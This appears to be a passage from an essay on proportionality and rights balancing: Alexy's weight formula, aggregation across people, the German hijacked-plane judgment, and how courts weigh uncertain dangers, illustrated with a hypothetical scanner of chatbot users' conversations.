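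On the nine-step scale, an interference in the middle of the moderate range has a value of 16, and a catastrophe 256. With the same weak evidence, the formula now gives 16 / (256 × 1/4) = 1/4, so safety prevails easily. The nine-step scale has eight doublings between the lightest and the gravest harm, while the reliability scale has only two. Weak evidence can therefore reduce the weight of a danger by a factor of four at most, which still leaves a catastrophe at 64.

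Alexy remarked that the reliability scale could be refined as well. If its nine values ran from 1 down to 1/256, the middle of the lowest grade would be 1/128, and privacy would prevail again.

| Scale for intensity | Scale for reliability | Calculation | Prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps | Three steps | 2 / (4 × 1/4) = 2 | Privacy |
| Nine steps | Three steps | 16 / (256 × 1/4) = 1/4 | Safety |
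| Nine steps | Nine steps | 16 / (256 × 1/128) = 8 | Privacy |

The facts are the same in all three rows, so the choice of scale decides the case. The scale can also decide cases that don't involve catastrophes. If the eight deaths belong in the middle of the serious range (128), weak evidence gives 16 / (128 × 1/4) = 1/2, and safety wins a case that it lost on the three-point scale.

Alexy preferred coarse scales because judges must justify every grade they assign, and to do so they have to understand it. He thought nine grades were still intelligible, but asked what anyone could mean by "seriously slightly moderate", one of the grades on a scale of 27. His argument is fair for privacy or insult but less convincing for deaths, because anyone can understand the difference between eight deaths and several million.

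Duarte (2026), in *Una vez más*, avoids part of the problem by reading the two laws as separate limits, both of which a measure must meet. The gain and the certainty of the premises must each be at least as high as the loss, so a huge gain can't compensate for poor evidence. If the loss of privacy is 16 and the certainty is only 8 on the same scale, the scan is disproportionate however many people it might save. This reading is closer to the wording of Alexy's epistemic law, which makes the required certainty depend on the interference and doesn't mention the size of the danger. But it would forbid a moderate interference that might prevent a pandemic until the evidence was fairly good, which is hard to accept.

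Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has taken a position between the two. Gorzoni examines its ruling on a police search of personal data for hidden terrorists after the attacks of 11 September 2001 in *Structuring balancing within rational standards?*. The court accepted that a graver threat can justify acting on a lower probability. But it still required a concrete danger for an interference as intense as this search, and a general fear of terrorism did not qualify.

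### Where probability and numbers of people enter

Alexy explained that R describes what people know about the world, not the world itself, so it differs from the probability in an expected-value calculation, which it resembles. A regulator may have excellent data showing that one planner in 100 goes on to kill. The probability is low, but the premise is certain, so R is 1. If another regulator only suspects that an attack is almost sure to happen, the probability is high but R is low.

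Probability therefore has to be included in the intensity. In the scanner example it already is, because the eight deaths are an expected figure. The value of 1/2 reflects doubt about whether that figure is right. But the formula contains no rule for turning a probability into a grade. Under expected-value reasoning, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is as serious as one certain death. A judge using the formula has to decide separately whether it is equally serious or much more so. If she mistakes R for a probability, she will divide the danger by four when she should divide it by a million.

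The formula also has no term for the number of people affected. On the three-point scale, eight deaths and 8,000 deaths both score 4, though the expected harm is 1,000 times greater in the second case. Numbers can still affect the grade. Gorzoni reports that the German court called the interference intense partly because the police had obtained data on about 5.2 million people. But the formula does not specify how many people must be affected before a moderate interference becomes serious, or whether small losses to many people should be added up at all, which is a moral question.

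The result also depends on which options the judge compares. Scanning everyone tied with not scanning at all, but it averts only 0.1 more deaths than the previous section's narrower scan of reported users. If that additional gain is light and the additional loss of privacy is still moderate, the result is 2 / (1 × 1/2) = 4. Even if the gain is moderate, the result is 2, so privacy prevails either way. Ranking all the options by expected value includes this comparison automatically, but someone using Alexy's formula has to think of it.

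### Are the numbers arbitrary?

The US judge Antonin Scalia compared balancing to asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Petersen, in *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones*, turns this complaint into a technical objection. An ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, ranks things without measuring the distance between them. A ratio scale, such as weight in kilograms, also shows how many times greater one thing is than another. Multiplication and division make sense only on a ratio scale, because nobody can conclude from the finishing places that the winner ran twice as fast as the runner-up. Judges can often say that one interference is worse than another, but they cannot show that it is twice as bad. Petersen concludes that an arbitrary choice of numbers can determine the result.

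The scanner example confirms this. The three sets of numbers below all rank light, moderate and serious harms in the same order, and the reliability of the safety gain is 1/2 in each.

| Values for light, moderate and serious | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 / (3 × 1/2) = 1.33 | Privacy prevails |
| 1, 2, 4 | 2 / (4 × 1/2) = 1 | Tie |
| 1, 3, 9 | 3 / (9 × 1/2) = 0.67 | Safety prevails |

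Borowski, in *On Apples and Oranges*, replies that the numbers only illustrate a judgment, and that a court only needs to know which side weighs more to decide a case. He adds that three grades are almost as easy to justify as a simple ranking. His reply holds when the premises on both sides are equally reliable and the abstract weights are equal. Any rising set of numbers then produces the same winner, because serious beats moderate whether the values are 4 and 2 or 9 and 3. But the reply fails when a judge has to weigh seriousness against the strength of the evidence, because the answer then depends on how much worse serious is than moderate. Disputes about risk nearly always require this, so the objection is strongest where a formula for rights and risks would be most useful.

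Duarte defends scales that double at each step on the ground that losing the same amount of press freedom a second time hurts more than losing it the first time. This supports values that rise by growing amounts, but it doesn't justify doubling in particular, since tripling would fit the argument equally well.

Some scholars have tried to do without a common measure. Petersen describes a proposal by Christoph Engel to compare percentages. Engel's method divides a measure's benefit by the greatest possible benefit, divides the loss it causes by the greatest possible loss, and subtracts the second figure from the first. The scanner's benefit is easy to calculate, because it averts eight of the ten deaths expected from the 1,000 planners, or 80%. It is harder to say what percentage of all possible privacy users lose when software reads their chats. Petersen doubts that anyone could say whether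 such a figure is 30, 40 or 50. The method also assumes that the two values are equally important, which is often disputed.

Abstract weight may also lead a judge to count the same consideration twice, by giving the safety gain a 4 because people would die and then giving life an abstract weight of 4. García-Yzaguirre (2026), in *Abstract Weight Revisited*, defends abstract weight as a priority between two principles that does not depend on how severe the interference is in a given case, and that other considerations can override. The distinction between abstract weight and severity is clear enough in theory. To avoid double counting in practice, however, a judge would have to grade the deaths only by how badly they set back the right to life, and almost any death would then receive the highest grade.

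*Alexy's Theory of Proportionality* goes further and recommends abandoning the formula. It warns that users can choose digits to get the result they want, and argues that three factors cannot capture everything that matters about human rights.

### Numbers as a display of premises

Alexy answered that the formula was never meant to replace argument. Each number stands for a proposition, such as "the interference with free expression is serious", which somebody has to defend, often on moral grounds. In the *Titanic* case, the second insult received a 4 because it humiliated a disabled man, which arithmetic cannot establish. Alexy compared the formula to a logical deduction, which shows how a conclusion follows from its premises without proving the premises true.

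Laying out the premises can also reveal one that a court has not stated. The German court upheld the cannabis ban on evidence that was merely plausible. The danger to public health could therefore count for at most 4 × 1/2 = 2, from which Alexy inferred that the loss of liberty could be no more than moderate. This inference also depends on the scale. With values of 1, 2 and 3, the danger would count for at most 1.5, and the loss of liberty would have to be light.

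The formula is therefore not quite as neutral as its defenders say, because the exchange rate between evidence and seriousness is itself a premise. This premise is especially easy to overlook because it is contained in the numbers, and no judge has to state it in writing. The best remedy is probably to repeat the calculation with several scales and rely on the result only if it stays the same.

Reasoning without numbers still depends on this premise. Sartor, in *Logic of proportionality reasoning with nonnumerical magnitudes*, argues that the laws of arithmetic bind people even when they compare quantities without explicit figures. A judge who writes that the danger is grave enough to justify acting on thin evidence has let the gravity of the danger make up for the weakness of the evidence, but her readers cannot tell how much. *Prioridad de la libertad, dinámicas inter-temporales y heterogeneidad*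 similarly defends the formulas of Alexy and Duarte because they open the reasoning to criticism, though it finds that they leave practical problems unsolved, such as the variety of interests that a single principle may protect.

That openness is useful even when judges disagree. Gorzoni notes that in the German data-search case, Judge Evelyn Haas considered the same factors as the majority and reached the opposite conclusion. People who disagree about the scanner can also identify what divides them. One may think that having software read private conversations is a serious interference even if no human sees them. Another may accept that the interference is moderate but deny that a company's own tests make the safety gain plausible. The first disagreement is about what privacy is worth, while testing the scanner could resolve the second.

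## Whether many small gains can outweigh one person's right

Judges who apply the proportionality test decide how serious a loss is, but they seldom explain whether gains to different people may be added together. Philosophers call this aggregation. The case for the hypothetical scanner depends on it, because the scanner would prevent an expected eight deaths while slightly reducing the privacy of 100 million chatbot users.

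The scanner imposes a small loss of privacy on each of many people, while without it the few people whom planners would kill face a grave loss. This reverses the usual worry that small gains to many people will outweigh one person's right. A theory that does not add up small losses across people may therefore favour the scan.

### Adding everything up

Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the highest expected total of well-being, whoever enjoys it. To apply this to the scanner, they need to measure death and loss of privacy in the same unit. Suppose that each person who dies loses 40 years of life, or about 21 million minutes. Eight deaths then take away 168 million minutes, which is about 1.7 minutes for each of the 100 million users. If the average user would give up more than 1.7 minutes of life to keep the software out of her conversations, the scan does more harm than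 good, even without counting the false positives.

The same arithmetic applies to the narrower scan of reported users.

| Choice | Extra deaths averted | Extra people scanned | Break-even loss per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan reported users instead of nobody | 7.9 | 1 million | 2 hours 46 minutes |
| Scan everyone instead of nobody | 8 | 100 million | 1.7 minutes |
| Scan everyone instead of reported users | 0.1 | 99 million | 1.3 seconds |

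A utilitarian could easily accept the narrower scan and reject its extension to everyone, since most people would probably give up more than 1.3 seconds to keep their privacy. Adding up gains and losses can therefore protect privacy quite well, but if well-being consists only of what people experience, it does so only while users mind being scanned. If the company scanned in secret and nobody ever found out, most of the loss would be left out of the total. Secrecy would then count in the scanner's favour, although most people think it makes surveillance worse.

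Adding up gains and losses across people can also justify convicting an innocent person. Suppose that convicting one innocent user of planning an attack would reassure the public enough for the company to drop an identity check, saving each user a minute. The savings total 190 years, far more than a 40-year prison sentence. Utilitarians usually answer that the truth would come out and that the resulting fear would outweigh the minutes saved. They are probably right, but their answer makes the user's freedom depend on whether other people learn the truth.

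### Rights that block the sum

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that some interests are too important to sacrifice for an overall benefit. He called a political right "a trump over the kind of trade-off argument that normally justifies political action" (quoted in Möller, *Dworkin's Theory of Rights in the Age of Proportionality*, 2017). In Möller's example, closing a communist newspaper might reduce strikes and so help to pay for schools and hospitals, but the editor's freedom of the press would still prevail.

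If rights are trumps, the company clearly may not read everyone's conversations to make insurance slightly cheaper. The idea is less helpful when the scanning is meant to prevent planned violence, because the potential victims have rights too. Dworkin accepted in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that a state may limit one person's right in order to protect another's, or to prevent a catastrophe, but he warned that the general interest of the majority is not a competing right. Each of the eight people whom the scanner would save will be a particular person with a right to life. Officials tend to speak of "public safety" because nobody can name these people in advance, but it seems wrong to treat their lives as merely part of the general interest for that reason. If so, both sides have rights that count as trumps, and the metaphor gives no way to choose between them.

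Möller recommends dropping the label. He thinks the valuable part of Dworkin's later work is its account of human dignity, which requires every policy to treat each person's life as equally important and to respect her responsibility for how she lives it.

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) treats rights as side constraints, meaning limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal. A person may not violate one right even to prevent five similar violations by others. Nozick's view might still allow a private company to run the scan if users freely agreed to it as a condition of using the chatbot, because the company would then violate no right. A state that ordered the scan would need a justification other than their consent.

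Nozick found risky acts much harder to deal with. Each innocent user has a one in 1,000 chance of a false flag, and if flags lead to armed raids, she also has a small chance of injury. A constraint against imposing any risk of injury would forbid driving and most police work. A constraint against only certain injury would let someone play Russian roulette on a stranger. Nozick could not derive a cut-off between the two from the idea of natural rights. He considered permitting risky acts if people compensated those they harmed, but noticed that people fear some harms even when compensation is guaranteed. Compensation might be an adequate remedy when a moderator skims a harmless conversation, but it is a poor one for an armed raid.

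This difficulty affects nearly every theory of rights. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) quotes the legal scholar Barbara Fried, who points out that even someone who aims a gun at another person and fires is not certain to hurt him, since the gun could misfire.

### Rights that give way to a large enough harm

Deontologists think that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results. Threshold deontologists, such as the legal philosopher Michael Moore, add that such an act becomes permissible when it would prevent enough harm. This matches a common intuition that the state should not read innocent people's messages to prevent one burglary but perhaps should to prevent a massacre.

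Larry Alexander, another legal philosopher, objected that any threshold is arbitrary. He asked why ten lives would justify the intrusion if nine would not. Moore answered that a vague boundary can still be real, just as heaps of sand exist even though nobody can say exactly how many grains make one. This seems a fair reply, and the law routinely sets somewhat arbitrary limits.

A more serious problem is deciding which scans to count together. Suppose reading innocent people's conversations is permissible only if it saves at least ten lives. Two rival companies each have 100 million different users, and each could avert eight deaths by scanning their conversations. Neither scan is permissible. If the companies merge, a single scan averts 16 deaths and becomes permissible, although no user's or potential victim's position has changed. The threshold could instead rise with the number of people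 scanned, for example by one life for every ten million. That solves the merger problem, but a fixed exchange rate between lives and privacy is still utilitarian summing, with more weight given to privacy.

### One complaint at a time

T. M. Scanlon, an American moral philosopher, does not add up gains and losses across people. According to his theory, contractualism, an act is right if it is justifiable to each person it affects. Someone can reject a principle because of what it does to her, but not because of the overall value of the outcome. The theory therefore compares the strongest individual complaint on each side. Rüger illustrates it with a choice between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. A contractualist saves Ann however many people would have headaches, whereas a utilitarian must let her die if there are enough of them.

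Many people like contractualism because it protects individuals from the crowd. But in the scanner case, the person with the strongest complaint is the potential victim of someone planning a murder. A user whose conversations are scanned has a much weaker complaint, and 100 million weak complaints do not combine into a strong one. So contractualism seems to support scanning everyone, unless the scan does grave harm. For example, if police killed a woman because of a false flag, her complaint would be as strong as a murder victim's.

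Some philosophers accept limited aggregation. As Steuwer describes it in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, numbers count when people face equal or similar harms, but not when a very large number of minor harms compete with a few grave ones. *So severe and close restraint*, an essay on trade-offs between lives and livelihoods, says that most contractualists accept something like this and argues that it leads them into a dilemma about which harms they may add. Under limited aggregation, wrongful imprisonments could count against the eight deaths, but a moderator's glance at a conversation could not, even if it happened 100 million times. An opponent of the scanner would therefore do better to document grave harms among the false positives than to multiply a small loss by the number of users.

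### Before or after anyone knows the outcome

Contractualists disagree about when to compare complaints. On the ex post version, people compare how badly off individuals will be in the outcome, even if nobody yet knows who they are. On the ex ante version, people compare each person's prospects before the decision, and discount a possible harm by how unlikely it is. Frick (2015) defends the ex ante version in *Contractualism and social risk*. Rüger, who opposes it, describes Frick's example of one million children threatened by a deadly virus.

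| Vaccine | What happens | Strongest complaint ex post | Strongest complaint ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg | A paralysed leg | Certain paralysis of a leg |
| 2 | Each child has a 0.1% chance of dying and otherwise recovers fully | Death | A 0.1% chance of death |
| 3 | 1,000 children, already identified, die and the rest recover fully | Death | Certain death |

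If the doctors choose vaccine 2, about 1,000 children will die. At least one death is practically certain, and death is worse than a paralysed leg, so the ex post version favours vaccine 1. The ex ante version favours vaccine 2.

Frick's main argument begins with a single child, Ann. Suppose a life in full health is worth 10, a life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 1 gives Ann an expected value of 8, and vaccine 2 gives her 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose vaccine 2, and the same is true of every other child. Doctors who chose vaccine 2 could truthfully tell each family that they had done what was best for its child. Scanlon originally took the ex post view but later changed his mind, crediting an earlier version of Frick's article.

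The two versions also give different answers about the scanner. There is about a 99.97% chance that at least one of the 800 planners it catches would have killed someone, so the ex post version supports scanning. For the ex ante version, suppose that the future victims are users and that nobody knows which ones. The scan lowers each user's risk of death by one in 12.5 million. In return, software reads her conversations and, if she is innocent, she has a one in 1,000 chance of being falsely flagged. Many users would refuse, and if they all have good reason to, the scan is unjustifiable under this version.

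A one in 12.5 million chance of losing 40 years is an expected loss of 1.7 minutes, the same as the utilitarian break-even point. When everyone has the same prospects, the option that is best for each person in expectation also has the highest expected total. The ex ante version therefore reaches the same result as adding gains and losses across people, even though it doesn't add them.

The result changes if the danger is concentrated. If all eight deaths would be among one million people, such as the former partners of violent men, the scan lowers each person's risk of death by one in 125,000. That adds almost three hours to each person's expected life, 100 times as much as before. Someone a planner has named as his target has an even stronger complaint. The ex ante version therefore gives a principled reason to treat a specific threat differently from a general one.

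Rüger argues that the ex ante version gives too much weight to ignorance. In his example, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes a bystander choose whether he shoots at Zeta or at the other 25. Zeta's glass is thin, so she would die. The others have thick glass that would save them, but the splinters would disfigure them, lowering each person's well-being from 10 to 9.5. Contractualists of both kinds protect Zeta. Now suppose the boxes are opaque, so that nobody knows who is behind the thin glass. Shooting at the thin glass gives each hostage an expected well-being of 25/26 × 10 = 9.62, while shooting at the others gives each 9.52. Under the ex ante version, the bystander may then have the villain shoot at the thin glass, which kills one person to spare 25 people minor injuries. Rüger cannot see why making the boxes opaque should make this difference.

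A company could exploit the same feature. Suppose that one million users write horror fiction and receive half of the false flags. Each then has a 5% chance of a false flag, compared with 0.05% for everyone else, and so has a much stronger complaint than the average user. If the company never measures its errors by group, the complaint seems to disappear. Frick's account partly answers this, because under it, ignorance is an excuse only where finding out would take more resources than people can fairly demand. Measuring error rates usually takes few resources, so the company would have to do it. But this does not help in Rüger's example, where nobody can find out.

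Rüger concludes that contractualists should amend the ex post version instead. That version has two serious problems. First, it appears to forbid building a large bridge, since someone usually dies in the construction, if no commuter's saved time can match a death. Second, it gives no clear verdict on extending the narrower scan to everyone. The extension catches ten more planners, which has about a 10% chance of saving anyone. A contractualist must either ignore that probability or, like Frick, discount the victim's complaint because of it.

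### The hijacked plane

Germany's constitutional court faced an extreme form of the conflict between numbers and rights. In January 2003, an armed man in a hijacked light aircraft circled above Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. Police evacuated the city centre, but the man, who was confused and acting alone, landed peacefully once the authorities had met his demands. Partly in response, Germany passed the Aviation Security Act of 2005, which let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a plane if someone intended to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop it. Six people who often flew challenged the law.

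The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* declared the power void. One ground was that the constitution did not allow the armed forces to use military weapons in such an emergency, a limit that the full court relaxed in 2012. The other was that the state may not deliberately kill innocent passengers and crew. The German constitution permits limits on the right to life but makes human dignity inviolable, and the court held that killing passengers to save others would treat those killed as mere objects.

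The court rejected several arguments for the law. It called the idea that passengers consent by boarding an "entirely preposterous fiction". It also rejected the argument that they would die anyway, because a life has the same protection no matter how little of it remains, and nobody on the ground could be sure how the flight would end. A pilots' association had testified that interceptor crews learn little about what is happening on board even in perfect weather, so the order might come too early. The court accepted that the state must also protect people on the ground, but only by means that the constitution allows.

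The number of people on the ground made no difference to the judgment. A utilitarian would shoot down the plane if enough of them were in danger. A contractualist might well do the same, since a passenger would lose minutes of life and an office worker would lose decades. The judgment fits Nozick's side constraints much better than either theory. But its claim that the state would kill passengers "as a means to save others" is questionable. The missile would protect the people below just as well if the plane carried only hijackers, so the passengers' deaths contribute nothing to the rescue. A defender of the judgment could reply that deliberately killing innocent people is wrong whether or not their deaths are useful.

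For a plane with only attackers on board, the Federal Constitutional Court applied the ordinary proportionality test and found that shooting it down would pass. Saving lives was a weighty enough aim, no milder method was equally effective, and the attackers could save themselves at any time by giving up their plan, which reduced the weight of the interference. The court also left open whether people might have a duty to sacrifice themselves if an attack threatened to destroy society or the constitutional state, so it did not rule out a threshold for the very worst cases. Lepsius, in a commentary on the case, asks whether security concerns may override individual lives and summarises the court's answer as "definitely not", which is too broad.

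The judgment has limited force for lesser interferences because it concerns deliberate killing. Innocent people can still be made to bear some burdens that benefit others. A woman whom the scanner wrongly flags can explain herself, complain and sue. Seven weeks after the judgment, the same court used balancing to decide the case about police searching personal data for hidden terrorists. Even a risk of death does not always prevent balancing. The court left the danger of debris hitting people on the ground to be judged case by case, although it thought the air force should not shoot where such harm was certain.

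The court's point about responsibility applies to the scanner. An attacker's loss counts for less because he chose to create the danger, but innocent users made no such choice, so their loss of privacy counts in full.

### Whether balancing hides moral choices

In *Proportionality: An assault on human rights?* (2009), the Greek constitutional scholar Stavros Tsakyrakis argued that judges use the test to present moral decisions as neutral measurement. He also argued that it erodes rights by giving weight to preferences that deserve none. His example was *Otto-Preminger-Institut v. Austria* (1994), in which the European Court of Human Rights allowed Austria to stop a private cinema from showing a film that many Catholics considered blasphemous. Nobody had to watch the film, but the court balanced freedom of expression against the religious feelings of people who disliked knowing that others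 could. If such feelings count, a film-maker's freedom depends on how many people object to her work and how strongly.

Möller (2012), in *Proportionality*, replies that the judges were at fault, because they could have refused, at the first step of the test, to accept protection from that kind of offence as a legitimate aim. The legal theorist Mattias Kumm similarly argues that a state may not limit rights merely because it disapproves of how someone lives. Matthias Klatt and Moritz Meister, who defend Alexy's version of the test, answer the charge of false neutrality much as Alexy did. They say a judge must still defend her premises on moral grounds.

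These replies show that an honest judge can use the test without hiding anything. They are a weaker answer to the worry that judges often do hide things, since the court in the Austrian case applied proportionality and still counted the offence.

Möller also denies that balancing has to mean adding up interests. Suppose a state killed a randomly chosen person and used his organs to save five others. Five lives are more than one, but everyone agrees that the killing would be disproportionate. Möller explains this by distinguishing the balancing of interests, which resembles cost-benefit analysis, from balancing as reasoning, in which a judge considers everything relevant, including how much sacrifice the state may demand of one person for the benefit of others. Balancing as reasoning avoids crude summing, but it also means that the test cannot settle whether small gains add up, because the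 judge must already have a view on that to apply it.

Möller's later article on Dworkin suggests where she might find one. Möller argues that a disproportionate policy gives too little weight to someone's interests and so fails to treat that person's life as equally important. He applies this to France's ban on face veils, which the European Court of Human Rights upheld in 2014. If the ban placed too great a burden on the women who wanted to wear them, France treated their lives as less important than other people's. George Letsas, another human rights scholar, has raised an objection that applies here: if every unfair burden violates a right, human rights law will expand to cover the whole of justice. Möller answers that rights require a reasonable distribution of burdens, not necessarily the best one. Equal importance gives the horror writers a good argument against the scanner, but a weaker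 one against a scan whose errors fall evenly on everyone.

### Values with no common measure

The constitutional theorists Grégoire Webber and Francisco Urbina argue that judges cannot weigh values such as privacy and safety against each other because they have no common unit. Philosophers call such values incommensurable. Webber accepts that reason can determine the choice between two laws if one has all the benefits of the other and interferes less, but he thinks it cannot if each law has an advantage the other lacks.

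Möller tests this on *Smith and Grady v. United Kingdom* (1999), about Britain's policy of dismissing gay soldiers to avoid tension in the ranks. A code of conduct was a milder alternative. Webber would agree that Britain should have preferred the code if it had worked equally well at no extra cost. But if it had cost a modest sum to run, he would have to say that there was no rational way to choose between a small expense and ending people's careers, which is hard to believe.

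Möller also uses the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's distinction between strong and weak incommensurability. If two values are strongly incommensurable, neither is weightier and they are not equal either, so no choice between them is mistaken. Judicial review of such choices would be pointless, because courts would have to accept whatever the legislature chose. If the values are weakly incommensurable, they have no common unit, but moral argument can still show which should prevail. Möller thinks that critics have often established only the weak kind, which does not undermine balancing as a form of reasoning.

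Virgílio Afonso da Silva, a Brazilian constitutional scholar, argues in *Comparing the Incommensurable* (2011) that values without a common unit may still be comparable. Judges compare a particular gain with a particular loss, and never have to rank privacy and safety in the abstract. This is easy to accept in extreme cases. Nearly everyone would let software read one message to save 1,000 lives, but would object if it read 100 million people's messages to prevent one stolen bicycle. The scanner falls between these extremes, where people may be able to compare the options and still disagree.

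Urbina also argues that balancing fails for lack of a unit if it means measuring, and gives judges almost no legal guidance if it means open-ended moral reasoning, although guidance is one of the main things people want from law. Möller accepts that the reasoning is open-ended, but he thinks constitutions are meant to work this way when they allow whatever limits are "necessary in a democratic society". Kumm adds that a court can ask a government for its reasons and test whether they make sense without having a complete theory of justice, much as Socrates questioned the Athenians. That is a good defence of courts, which hear both sides and publish their reasons, but it is less reassuring when a company does its own balancing with nobody to question it.

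### Whether rights lose their priority

Jürgen Habermas objected in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992) that balancing turns rights into ordinary values. A right is supposed to be a firewall against appeals to the general good. He argued that this firewall collapses if a large enough public benefit can always outweigh the right.

Klatt and Meister reply that a right can have priority and still be subject to balancing. A court can give it a higher abstract weight than a public interest, so that only a strong reason will override it. Kumm comes closer to Habermas by excluding some reasons before balancing begins. He and the philosopher Alec Walen have also argued that judges should demand a much stronger justification for using someone as a means than for harming someone who happens to be in the way.

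Even if a court gives a right more weight, enough small benefits could still outweigh it if judges may add them up. To preserve the priority that Habermas wanted for rights, a court would also need a rule about which benefits it may add together. Limited aggregation is probably the best candidate. Under it, a court could count the eight deaths against an innocent woman's claim to be free of armed police, but would not count the slight reassurance that millions of other users might feel from knowing that the company was watching her.

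## How courts judge dangers that have not yet happened

In 2003, Czech health officials fined Pavel Vavřička for refusing to have his two teenage children vaccinated against polio, hepatitis B and tetanus. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Case of Vavřička and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2021), he argued that his refusal endangered nobody, partly because the last case of polio was in 1960. But the absence of polio since then could also be evidence that vaccination works.

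Whenever a measure limits a right to prevent harm, people can document the interference as it happens, but the harm is only a forecast, and if the measure succeeds, the harm never occurs. Of the 800 planners whom the hypothetical scanner catches, eight would have killed someone. Nobody could tell which eight, so the company could not point to a single person it had saved. Crime statistics would not help much either, because in a population of 100 million with about 5,000 homicides a year, chance alone typically moves the annual count up or down by about 70, which would hide a fall of eight.

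### Probability and confidence

Alexy's reliability variable separates the probability of a harm from confidence in that probability. For example, an engineer might estimate that a new kind of battery has a one in 1,000 risk of fire, but admit that the true risk could be anywhere from one in 100 to one in 100,000.

The European Court of Human Rights noted in 2024 that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific body on climate change, had medium confidence that human-caused climate change increases deaths from heat. The IPCC had high confidence that older adults are among those at highest risk.

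Canada's civil standard of proof applies to the government's factual claims, but it does not require the government to show that a disaster is more than 50% likely. The government can prove that there is probably a 1% chance of a disaster, and the judge can then ask whether that chance justifies interfering with a right. If the evidence cannot show whether the chance is 1% or 0.001%, the government has a problem of proof. Gathering more data helps with that problem, but not when the chance is small and already well known.

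### How much proof the state needs

Canadian courts let governments act before the science is settled if they have a "reasoned apprehension of harm". In *R. v. Butler* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a ban on violent and degrading pornography, although researchers disagreed about whether such material leads to violence against women. In *Harper v. Canada* (2004), the court applied the same standard to a cap on election advertising by groups other than parties and candidates. The majority accepted that rich groups might otherwise dominate the debate, although nobody could measure the effect. Three dissenting judges called the dangers "wholly hypothetical". Fear alone does not meet the standard, but judges can disagree, as they did in *Harper*, about whether a plausible account of the harm is enough without data.

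The precautionary principle in EU law lets authorities act against a serious danger before scientists have established that it exists. Mougan and colleagues, writing about safety tests for AI models, describe it as binding on EU administration. The European Commission's guidance of 2000 says that precautionary measures should be proportionate, consistent with similar measures and open to review as the science develops. In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), an EU court upheld a ban on adding an antibiotic to animal feed, a practice that might have spread resistant bacteria to people. The court held that the authorities did not have to wait for proof of harm but could not act on a purely hypothetical risk.

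Precaution can also count against a measure. The interference is certain, but some of its consequences, like the danger, can only be predicted. People who know that software scans their chats may stop asking about illness or politics, and nobody knows how many would. A judge who gives weight to weak evidence of danger should give the same weight to equally weak evidence of this harm.

Deference can largely cancel the government's burden of proving a danger, because a court that accepts any reasonable forecast will side with the government in most cases where experts disagree. Courts defer partly because legislatures have a democratic mandate and partly because judges are not scientists. Mougan and colleagues note that EU regulators have some discretion over complex technical assessments that a court could not repeat any better in hindsight. Judges can still review how an authority reached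 its decision, which *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* distinguishes from reviewing the result. They do not need to make their own forecast to check whether the authority consulted experts and considered alternatives, but a careful procedure can still produce a bad forecast.

### Compulsory vaccination

Czech law requires parents to have their children vaccinated against nine diseases. Officials can fine parents who refuse, but only once and no more than about €400, and nurseries must turn unvaccinated children away. Doctors may not vaccinate anyone by force. Vavřička paid a fine and costs totalling about €110. The other five applicants were children whom nurseries had refused or excluded. All six relied on the right to respect for private life, which covers a person's physical integrity.

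The evidence about the vaccines was strong, and medical bodies broadly agreed that they were effective and safe for nearly everyone. The government said that about 100,000 Czech children were vaccinated each year and that five or six of them, roughly one in 18,000, suffered serious, potentially lifelong harm. The forecast was about the effect of the legal duty. Czech medical authorities warned that fewer parents would vaccinate their children if the state only recommended vaccination, and several other European countries had recently tightened their rules because voluntary vaccination was declining.

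The European Court of Human Rights found no violation in the Czech Republic's compulsory childhood vaccination by sixteen votes to one, according to its press release, *Court's first judgment on compulsory childhood vaccination* (2021). The court gave the Czech authorities a wide margin of appreciation, meaning room to make their own policy, because European states agreed that vaccination was valuable but disagreed on whether to compel it. It also considered national authorities better placed to set health policy. The judges relied on "social solidarity", meaning that people for whom a vaccine carries a remote risk may have to accept it to protect the few who cannot have it. They also pointed to the modest fine, the medical exemptions and a limited exemption for conscience.

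The judges barely applied the necessity step. Some European states rely entirely on recommendations, which is some evidence that a milder policy can work. A stricter court would have asked why it would not work in the Czech Republic. The judges answered that the "notional availability" of less intrusive means did not change their conclusion, and that they only had to decide whether the authorities had stayed within their margin.

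The court was more demanding about people whom a preventive measure injures. It said that compensation for vaccine injuries is relevant to whether a compulsory system is acceptable. Czech law offered no compensation without proof of fault between 2014 and 2020, but the court gave this little weight because none of the applicants had been vaccinated against their will. By the same reasoning, a state that orders a scan of private conversations should compensate the people it wrongly flags, since it knows in advance that there will be some.

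### Pandemic curfews and time limits

Germany's "emergency brake" of April 2021 dealt with a much less familiar danger. It applied automatically in any city or district where the seven-day total of new Covid-19 infections exceeded 100 per 100,000 people for three days in a row. A household could meet only one person from outside, not counting that person's young children, and people had to stay at home between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. except for work, emergencies and care.

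Opponents asked Germany's Federal Constitutional Court to immediately suspend a night curfew imposed by federal law. In *Applications for a preliminary injunction against night curfews imposed by federal law* (2021), the court refused, without deciding whether the curfew was constitutional. IamExpat's *Top German court rejects petition to throw out night-time curfew* explains that the judges compared the consequences of suspending a curfew that later proved lawful with those of keeping one that later proved unlawful. They thought suspending a lawful curfew would put the population at considerable risk.

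The court issued its full ruling, *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021), in November. It found serious interferences with family life and the free development of one's personality, and held that the curfew also restricted personal liberty. It noted that people could not make up the meetings they had missed.

When parliament passed the law, 5,049 Covid-19 patients were in intensive care and only 6.9% of the population had received both doses of a vaccine. The twelve medical and scientific bodies that answered the court's questions agreed that fewer contacts mean fewer infections. But experts had not settled how much a curfew adds, and they could not fully separate its effects from those of the other restrictions in force at the time.

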